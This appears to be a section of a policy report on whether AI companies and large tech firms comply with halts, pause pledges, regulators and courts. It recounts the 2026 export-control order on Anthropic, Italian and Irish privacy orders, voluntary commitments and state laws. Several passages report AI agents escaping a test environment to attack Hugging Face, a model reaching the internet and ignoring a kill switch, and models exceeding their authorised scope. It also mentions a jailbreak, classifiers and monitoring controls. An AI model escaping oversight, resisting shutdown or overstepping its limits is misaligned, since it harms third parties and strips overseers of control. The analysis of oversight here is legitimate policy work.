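A court would have had difficulty settling the matter, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that the agency violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but the Supreme Court said in 2025 that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds.

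Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, 11 days into the halt. It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether the order was lawful. Agencies have avoided rulings this way before. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an arms exporter's appeal as moot after the State Department agreed to end its policy of refusing him licences.

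Export-control law might restrict training indirectly. Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest example of controlled technology, and a control on them would bar Anthropic's foreign employees from handling them. If Commerce sent a letter imposing such a control on a partly trained model, many of the developer's engineers would have to stop working on the training run, but its American staff could continue.

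### Why American customers lost access too

The order still allowed Anthropic to serve American citizens and permanent residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build a system that could. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that this software can automatically send requests to a controlled model on behalf of staff of any nationality.

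A company that faces heavy penalties and cannot tell which customers it is forbidden to serve will tend to refuse them all. Refusing everyone also caused fairly little disruption in this case, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A pause order based on a compute threshold would not produce the same caution, because a developer knows how many operations its training run has used.

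The order also required Anthropic's foreign employees to stop using both models. Outsiders could not see whether they did, and Anthropic did not describe in either of its statements how it enforced this.

### Eighteen days of bargaining

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Anthropic was under pressure because it had recently filed for a stock market listing and its rivals could keep selling their best models. The government was under pressure too. According to Steptoe, security specialists complained in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders.

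*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with the foreign staff of both those partners and Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and compute for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

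The safety gain may have been small. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from users that the model had become worse at coding and basic biology. But the government got promises about future models that went well beyond fixing the jailbreak, in return for lifting an order that might not have survived in court.

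Mayer Brown reports that on the day of the partial clearance, another company released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. These were evidently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* says went through a government preview before their wider release in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. Anthropic had resisted such a request on 12 June, but OpenAI apparently found it much more persuasive two weeks later, after seeing what could follow from resisting.

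### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found no legal basis for the large-scale collection of personal data to train the model, and objected that OpenAI neither informed the people whose data it collected nor checked its users' ages. The company could face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

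OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day of the order's publication on 31 March, and refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March. On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

Read literally, the order covered Italians' data wherever OpenAI processed it, including data the model had already learned from. OpenAI closed the service to the public in Italy but kept the same model running in the rest of the world. Removing some Italians' details from a trained model would have been technically very difficult, and the Garante focused on the terms for reopening the service.

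In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI called disproportionate and said was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, leaving the Garante with nothing to collect after three years of proceedings. The threat of losing Italy had already led OpenAI to make the changes within four weeks.

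The Garante was less successful with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In January 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but many people in Italy could still use the website. DeepSeek had much less to lose than OpenAI, which wanted a future in the European market and had assets that European authorities could reach.

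### Ireland, Meta and X

The two Irish cases concern training itself, but only the data used for it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta and X for the whole European Union because both have their European headquarters in Dublin. Meta planned to start training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June 2024. The commission asked it to delay, and on 14 June Meta agreed, though it said it was disappointed. Meta also postponed launching its AI assistant in Europe, saying that a version without local data would be second-rate.

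Meta agreed to wait without a formal order or a fine, but the commission could have issued an order, and campaigners had just filed complaints in 11 countries. During the pause, European regulators issued a joint opinion on AI training, and Meta offered clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more filtering of personal details. Meta began training on the posts on 27 May 2025, 347 days after agreeing to wait.

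X was less cooperative. It had begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, its AI model, on 7 May 2024, before most of them could opt out. The commission told Ireland's High Court that X had refused to stop or to postpone the next version of Grok. It applied for an urgent order on 6 August, and two days later X promised the court that it would suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made the promise permanent and the commission ended the case, again without a fine. In April 2025 the commission opened a separate inquiry into whether the training had been lawful.

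X, like Anthropic, resisted officials but gave way when the matter became legal. Breaking a promise to a court can be contempt, so X risked much more from a breach after 8 August than before. But it had already been using the posts for three months, and a promise not to use them again does not remove what a model has learned from them.

Neither company stopped building models. Meta released Llama 3.1, then its largest model, in July 2024, five weeks after agreeing to the delay. X's sister company xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after X's promise to the court.

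| Halt | Legal force | Speed of compliance | Cost to the company | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Binding order, with a possible fine | About a day | Italian users for 28 days, and refunds | Privacy notice, objection form and age check |
| Meta: training on Europeans' posts, 2024–25 | Request from a regulator able to issue an order | Before training was due to start | A 347-day delay, and a later European launch for its assistant | Better notices and objection form, after a joint opinion from regulators |
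| X: training Grok on Europeans' posts, 2024 | Court application, then a promise to the court | Two days from the application | Future use of three months of posts | No end for those posts: X made its promise permanent |
| Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Immediate licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | Under five hours | Fable 5 for 18 days and Mythos 5 for 14 or more, then stricter filters | New safeguards, government tests and promises about future models |

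### From a visible product to a hidden training run

These cases suggest that large companies obey clear orders even when they disagree with them. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up a leading product at once, without waiting for a court, even though the legal grounds for the orders were disputed. Companies complied less reliably with requests. Meta agreed to one, but Anthropic and X waited until the law was involved. A government that wanted a pause would therefore be much more likely to get one with a binding order than by appealing to the companies' sense of responsibility.

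But defying the orders would have been pointless for Anthropic and OpenAI, because their customers would have noticed at once. The hypothetical Larch estimated only a 50% chance of being caught. A company's prompt obedience when everyone is watching is weak evidence of what it would do when it might not be caught.

The activity in the Irish cases was harder to see from outside, and the regulator relied heavily on what the companies disclosed. Meta had notified its users of the plan, as European law required, and X had a public setting that mentioned training. Neither halt depended on an inspector finding anything in a data centre. These cases suggest that a pause law should require developers to declare large training runs in advance, but a developer that meant to cheat would not declare the forbidden run.

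The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. Fable is a counterexample, because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled or rented and could switch it off itself. The argument is stronger when a company wants to evade an order, because Commerce could not have switched Fable off without the cooperation of Anthropic or its cloud suppliers.

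How much a company must give up also affects whether it complies. During its 18 days under the order, Anthropic kept selling its older models and could keep training new ones. It called the order a misunderstanding and expected to have it reversed soon. The companies that resumed were also each able to do so by fixing something specific, such as a filter or a privacy notice. A developer under a general pause might have nothing to fix, and after several months it would have a much stronger reason to resist than Anthropic had in June.

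Each halt applied to a single company, so a moratorium on all frontier developers could be easier to enforce in some ways and harder in others. Anthropic obeyed even though its rivals could take its customers, and a moratorium that stopped the rivals too would remove that risk. But officials had to watch only one company, and the administration was already on bad terms with it. Under a moratorium, they would have to monitor every frontier developer at once, including some with more friends in the White House.

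The government's speed is the most encouraging part of the record for supporters of a pause. Commerce acted about a day after Jassy's call, with doubtful authority and no interagency review. But it acted because Amazon had found a fault while using a publicly sold product, and customers can't test a model that is still in training.

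## How AI companies have kept their own promises and the first AI laws

Frontier developers have also voluntarily promised restraint, and American states have begun to turn some of those promises into law. The companies have a fair record on public promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing safety documents, but a worse record on promises that are difficult to keep or that outsiders cannot check. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their own training, though no law required it.

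### Promises made in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. Nine more companies signed over the following year, and none of the sixteen promised to stop training.

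*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent but undisclosed security would get the same score as a company with none. The scores therefore reflect how well companies demonstrate compliance more than whether they comply. A promise to halt training would be just as hard to score from outside.

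The promise closest to a pause is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

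The companies were to choose their own thresholds and judge whether their models had crossed them. They noted that their approaches might change as the science developed. They could withhold commercially sensitive details from the public but would tell governments more. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that companies could easily manipulate the tests, and that testing was of little use unless a regulator could block a dangerous model.

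Signatories of the Seoul commitments also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, puts the number of signatories at 20, while METR has counted 12 companies with such a policy. Musk's xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and took six. Time reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the commitments, because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring them.

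Those disputes were about paperwork, but in 2026 the promise to halt development came closer to a real test. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines the company's risk levels, committed OpenAI to halting further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI then gave GPT-6 Astra that rating for cyberattacks. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* explains that the rating means the model can carry out advanced attacks on its own. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls. In September, OpenAI released the model with restrictions on the most advanced cyber work.

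OpenAI evidently decided that its safeguards were good enough, and it may have been right. But it had set the threshold, rated the model and judged the safeguards itself, and the release of a flagship product depended on the result.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The original version committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. This commitment did not generally depend on what competitors did.

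Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic still promises to keep the original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. A company with a long lead can stop for a while without falling behind, so the promise now applies when it is easiest to keep. It may seldom apply, since the leading American developers are so closely matched.

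Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its example would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that neither had happened. He also argued that Anthropic needs to stay at the frontier to do useful safety research, and that it would lose credibility on the risks if it stopped while others went ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped come up with the idea of such policies, gave a less flattering reason. He said the pledge had created pressure to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments, and had brought little safety. He also thought Anthropic would achieve more by aiming for goals within its reach.

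Karnofsky's first point suggests that even a company that wrote the rule voluntarily and believed in it can be tempted to test gently, a temptation that coordinated pausing was meant to reduce. A law could reduce the pressure by having outsiders do the measuring, or by using a limit that requires little judgement, such as a count of computing operations.

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer accepted that the change made sense on its own terms, because Anthropic holding back a dangerous model does not make the world much safer if OpenAI is willing to release a similar one. But he objected to Anthropic's statement that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone, and thought "will not" was more accurate. He read the new policy as an admission that voluntary commitments do not work.

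That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. In the nearly two and a half years that the pledge lasted, Anthropic apparently never announced a pause under it. The company withdrew the pledge before it had to choose in public between stopping and breaking its word, so nobody knows what it would have done. Even so, the withdrawal is a problem for enforcement, because competitors have no reason to rely on a promise that a company can cancel before it becomes hard to keep.

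In his November essay, Amodei made another promise in passing, saying that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would discover such a mistake and then act on it. The 2023 pledge at least referred to tests and required safeguards, which outsiders could compare with what the company did. The new promise depends only on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so it would be almost impossible to show that they had broken it.

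### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about such risks. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

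New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In 2026 Illinois approved SB 315, which goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring developers to use an outside auditor. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York dropped one from RAISE after fierce opposition. Both states now only ask developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Without an auditor, a state official has to judge compliance mainly from documents the company wrote.

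None of these laws lets an official halt training, although two earlier versions came closer. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Many companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

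According to CSIS, the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law. The companies' compliance with these laws is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a pause.

SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic had put its pause pledge in the framework it wrote for California, it could still have cancelled the pledge lawfully. But it would have been bound until then, and could not have ignored the pledge when a model failed a test. A developer could not rewrite a limit set by the statute itself.

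### The complaints against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber risk "high". Midas argued that, at that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against a model acting on aims its makers did not intend, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

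OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied, and called the framework's wording ambiguous. It read the passage as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that autonomy. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The two sides were arguing over a sentence that OpenAI had written. If courts accept any reasonable reading a developer gives its own rules, developers have an incentive to write vague ones, and SB 53 does little to stop them. The case is too uncertain to count as a clear violation, but when its own rule could be read two ways, OpenAI released the model under the more convenient reading.

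A second set of accusations followed in September. Under the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May, every new model should receive a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The levels determine which safeguards apply. Capital reports that Midas found no published levels for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it complies with the law and publishes its results in its frameworks and each model's technical documents.

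This accusation is easier to check, because anyone can look for the levels. OpenAI could still have assigned them privately, and whether that would satisfy the law depends on what its framework promised to publish. The company had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to Midas, has no separate assessment for loss of control, an awkward omission after the events of July.

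That month, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

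Bonta brought the case under the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, although SB 53 forbids companies from breaking their own safety policies. He has apparently not fined OpenAI over any of the Midas accusations. In the new suit, he asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each misleading statement.

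The injunction Bonta wants would worry OpenAI far more, because it could control how the company trains and tests its models, and breaching it would be contempt of court. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for something even closer to a pause. He applied for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A judge who granted it would impose a condition on training that no legislature has yet enacted.

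OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It argued that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

The complaint also bears on whether a government would learn of a breach. It alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later, and that the company answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If the allegations are true, the state did not get a prompt and full account from either the company's own monitoring or a legal demand for documents. A company would find it much harder to overlook a forbidden training run than a group of runaway agents, but it could answer questions about the run just as slowly.

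### One framework for the law and another for use

OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is the basis of its approach to the gravest risks, while its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices meet regulators' requirements. Zvi accuses Anthropic of a similar division because it kept its Responsible Scaling Policy when it wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. He takes this as proof that the company will prepare one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

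Anthropic announced the compliance framework in December 2025 and said that the scaling policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. An innocent explanation for this arrangement is that a careful company will promise a state only what it is sure it can deliver, and put its more ambitious aims in a document it can change without legal consequences.

But the arrangement weakens enforcement even if nobody means to deceive. SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow the framework it wrote for the law, so its lawyers have a strong reason to keep the commitments in that document modest. Any stricter promise in the other document stays voluntary. The Midas accusations suggest that staff may also work from the document they regard as real and neglect the legally binding one.

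Bonta's lawsuit may avoid this problem. It treats OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards as statements that misled the public, so it does not depend on which framework they appeared in. If the argument succeeds, companies will have to be more careful about their voluntary promises and may make fewer of them.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and also covered unreleased models. It followed two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic limited its pause to the riskier kinds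 of reinforcement learning and also halted cyber tests by outside organisations.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls during their pauses. OpenAI's new system alerts staff within 30 minutes to worrying activity by a model and automatically pauses the work if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. He thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

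Within weeks, another OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent did not respond when staff activated a "kill switch". The company then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and later said this had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard. OpenAI gave no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

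Anthropic's next halt differed in that, according to Amodei, no incident or credible concern had prompted it. He announced on 30 November that pretraining of the next model would wait from November until January. He said he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard and would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while tests continued.

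Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect existing products. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the same month that pretraining should have begun.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for coming releases, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the large run | Other training |
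| Anthropic, summer | Two incidents, one in a British government test | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Other training |
| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet without permission | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | A public release planned for October | No new date | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
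| Anthropic, November to January | No incident: the company raised its safety standard | Pretraining of the next model, some releases and some internal use | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects, and sales of current models |

It is hard to establish how much these halts set developers back. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are so close together. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in that time if its research stopped while its rivals continued, but Anthropic's research did not stop. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, the company could lose six weeks and still make far more progress over the year than it had the year before.

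Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches warns against attributing the rise to the essay, because MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares.

Anthropic made real changes during the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also checking whether major changes to its training methods would make models harder to monitor before it adopts them. If Anthropic needed to do this work anyway, the pause set the company back by less than the full length of the delay.

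Outsiders could verify some of these halts better than others. Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, but they studied how the agents had behaved and did not audit whether training had stopped. The public has little to verify the September pause with beyond statements from OpenAI and from any employee willing to contradict it.

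The best outside evidence for Anthropic's delay is its share prospectus. In the version filed on 26 October, before the original start date had passed, Anthropic listed its recent decision to delay pretraining by "more than a month" among the risks to investors, according to Tech Trenches. The filing cannot show whether the security work justifies a restart in January, and Anthropic has reserved that decision for itself.

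METR's researchers have examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, so an outsider with that sort of access could probably find out whether a pretraining run had begun. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Zvi thinks neither has fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

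### Restraint on whose terms

Read optimistically, this record suggests that frontier developers will accept restraint. They have repeatedly stopped work without being ordered to, and Anthropic did so in November even though it had no accident to explain. Nolan notes that both companies endorsed their employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement within hours of its publication. Anthropic wrote in August that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. It would have little reason to ask for a limit if it intended to defy any that was set.

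Amodei also describes how recruiting could push companies to keep such promises. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He finds that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Zvi likes the effect but suspects that some candidates cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate its importance. Even if the pressure is weaker than Amodei suggests, it could matter during a pause, because a company that wanted to break the law would need its engineers' help.

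The sceptical reading is that companies accept only restraint that they design and can end. Every halt in the table fits this reading, because the company chose what to stop, decided when the problem was solved, and usually kept selling its existing models. OpenAI released Astra within days of ending its August restrictions. Anthropic gave up the one pledge that might have forced it to stop at a bad moment, and industry opposition helped defeat the bill that would have required a complete shutdown capability.

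One dispute supports parts of both readings. In the same week that Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its scaling policy, it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set a deadline, and Transformer reported that he might declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic was willing to risk government business, and possibly much more, for limits it believed in. It would probably keep to a pause it agreed with under similar pressure, but it might resist one it thought wrong just as firmly, at least until a court or a binding order settled it.

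The sceptical reading explains the voluntary record better, especially the loss of Anthropic's pledge. But it goes too far if it means that companies would disobey restraint imposed by others. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of a binding order that it considered mistaken. The voluntary halts mainly show what companies do when they have discretion. They keep definitions loose, stop for weeks instead of months, and decide for themselves when to resume. A pause law that left those choices to developers would probably produce similar halts.

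OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped a large part of their training for several weeks in 2026, so they can no longer plausibly excuse disobeying such a law by arguing that a halt of that size and length is impractical or would ruin them. Neither has yet stopped for six months, or stayed stopped while a rival released a clearly better model. Anthropic could face a milder version of that competitive pressure in January if its security work is unfinished and its competitors are ready to train.

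## The enforcement record of large technology companies

Governments have been giving binding orders to large technology companies for much longer than to AI developers. Among these companies, Google and Meta also train frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the chips. Their response has depended a good deal on what the law demanded. They contest fines for years and often keep the money in the meantime. When ordered to change a business, they tend to choose the changes that protect the most revenue. The one outright ban was on TikTok. The suppliers that had to carry it out obeyed almost at once, and then the government chose not to enforce it.

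### Facebook's consent orders

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users their information was private and then shared it. The settlement was a consent order, which binds a company for years and can lead to fines if the company breaches it. Facebook had to stop misleading users about privacy, run a privacy programme, and have an outside firm assess the programme every two years for 20 years.

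The assessments did not expose the best-known failure, in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook knew about this by December 2015. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook paid to assess its privacy programme, reported that the controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. The public learned the full story in March 2018 from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Embedded evaluators at an AI company would have much closer access than PwC had, but they could make the same mistake if they mostly reviewed procedures the company described to them.

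The FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook in July 2019, and a federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, according to the agency. The penalty equaled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue, proportionally far more than most of the fines described below. Facebook's shares still rose on the day news of the penalty leaked, presumably because investors had feared something worse, such as limits on how the company used data.

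In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, as Facebook was by then called, of breaking both the old order and the new one. WSGR Data Advisor (2023) reports that the FTC also alleged violations of the children's privacy rule. According to the FTC, Facebook promised in 2018 to cut off app developers' access to the data of people who had not used their apps for 90 days, but some developers kept that access until mid-2020. If the FTC is right, the breach continued throughout the settlement talks and for a short time after the court approved the penalty.

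The FTC proposed to bar Meta from profiting from data on users under 18, and from launching any new product until an assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme complied. The launch ban would have been a kind of pause, with the assessor deciding when it ended. Meta called the move a political stunt and sued to stop the proceeding. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* notes that this would be the third order to come from one complaint more than a decade old, and that an FTC commissioner questioned whether the ban on profiting from minors' data was sufficiently related to the earlier orders or violations.

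### Four billion euros, mostly uncollected

Besides Meta and X, Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises TikTok and LinkedIn for the whole European Union. Its published list of fines, last updated in April 2026, includes the status of each. Sorting the Data Protection Commission's list by the type of organisation gives these totals:

| Who was fined | Number of fines | Total imposed | Total collected | Share collected |
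|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 13 | €4.035 billion | €17.5 million | 0.4% |
| Everyone else, such as councils, banks and universities | 22 | €3.3 million | €2.6 million | 80% |

Under Irish law a fine does not become payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect it during an appeal, so the large companies are not refusing to pay. A company has 28 days to appeal, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). Meta has much more reason to hire lawyers for years over a €1.2 billion fine than a county council has over a €50,000 one. The largest sum any of these companies has paid is €17 million.

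The backlog of unpaid fines is hardly shrinking. The Journal (2024) found that companies had paid 0.6% of the total by late 2024, and the share is now about 0.5%. By January 2026, the regulator had collected €125,000 of the more than €530 million it imposed in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). Almost all of that €530 million was a single fine on TikTok, which also made up over two-fifths of the roughly €1.2 billion that regulators across Europe imposed in 2025, according to a DLA Piper survey reported by TechCentral.ie (2026). WhatsApp was still appealing a fine from August 2021 when the regulator updated its list in April 2026.

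A delayed fine can still influence a company, because the company has to warn its investors and may eventually lose the case. But delay makes the fine cheaper. If a company earns 5% a year on the money and the court adds no interest, paying five years late reduces the real cost by about a fifth. By then, the executives who made the decision that led to the fine may have left.

The regulator's decisions often order a company to change its practices, and one such order came fairly close to a halt. In May 2023, along with the €1.2 billion fine, the regulator ordered Meta to stop sending European Facebook users' data to the United States within five months. Had Meta complied, Facebook would have struggled to operate in Europe in its existing form. In July, before the deadline, the European Commission approved a new arrangement with Washington that gave such transfers a legal basis again, so Meta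 never had to decide whether to obey. A company facing a costly pause might reasonably hope that governments would change the rule before the deadline.

### Apple and a 75-word injunction

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over the App Store, where Apple charged a standard 30% commission on digital purchases inside iPhone apps. Epic lost most of its case, but in 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop prohibiting buttons and links that sent customers elsewhere to pay. The order was 75 words long, according to Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

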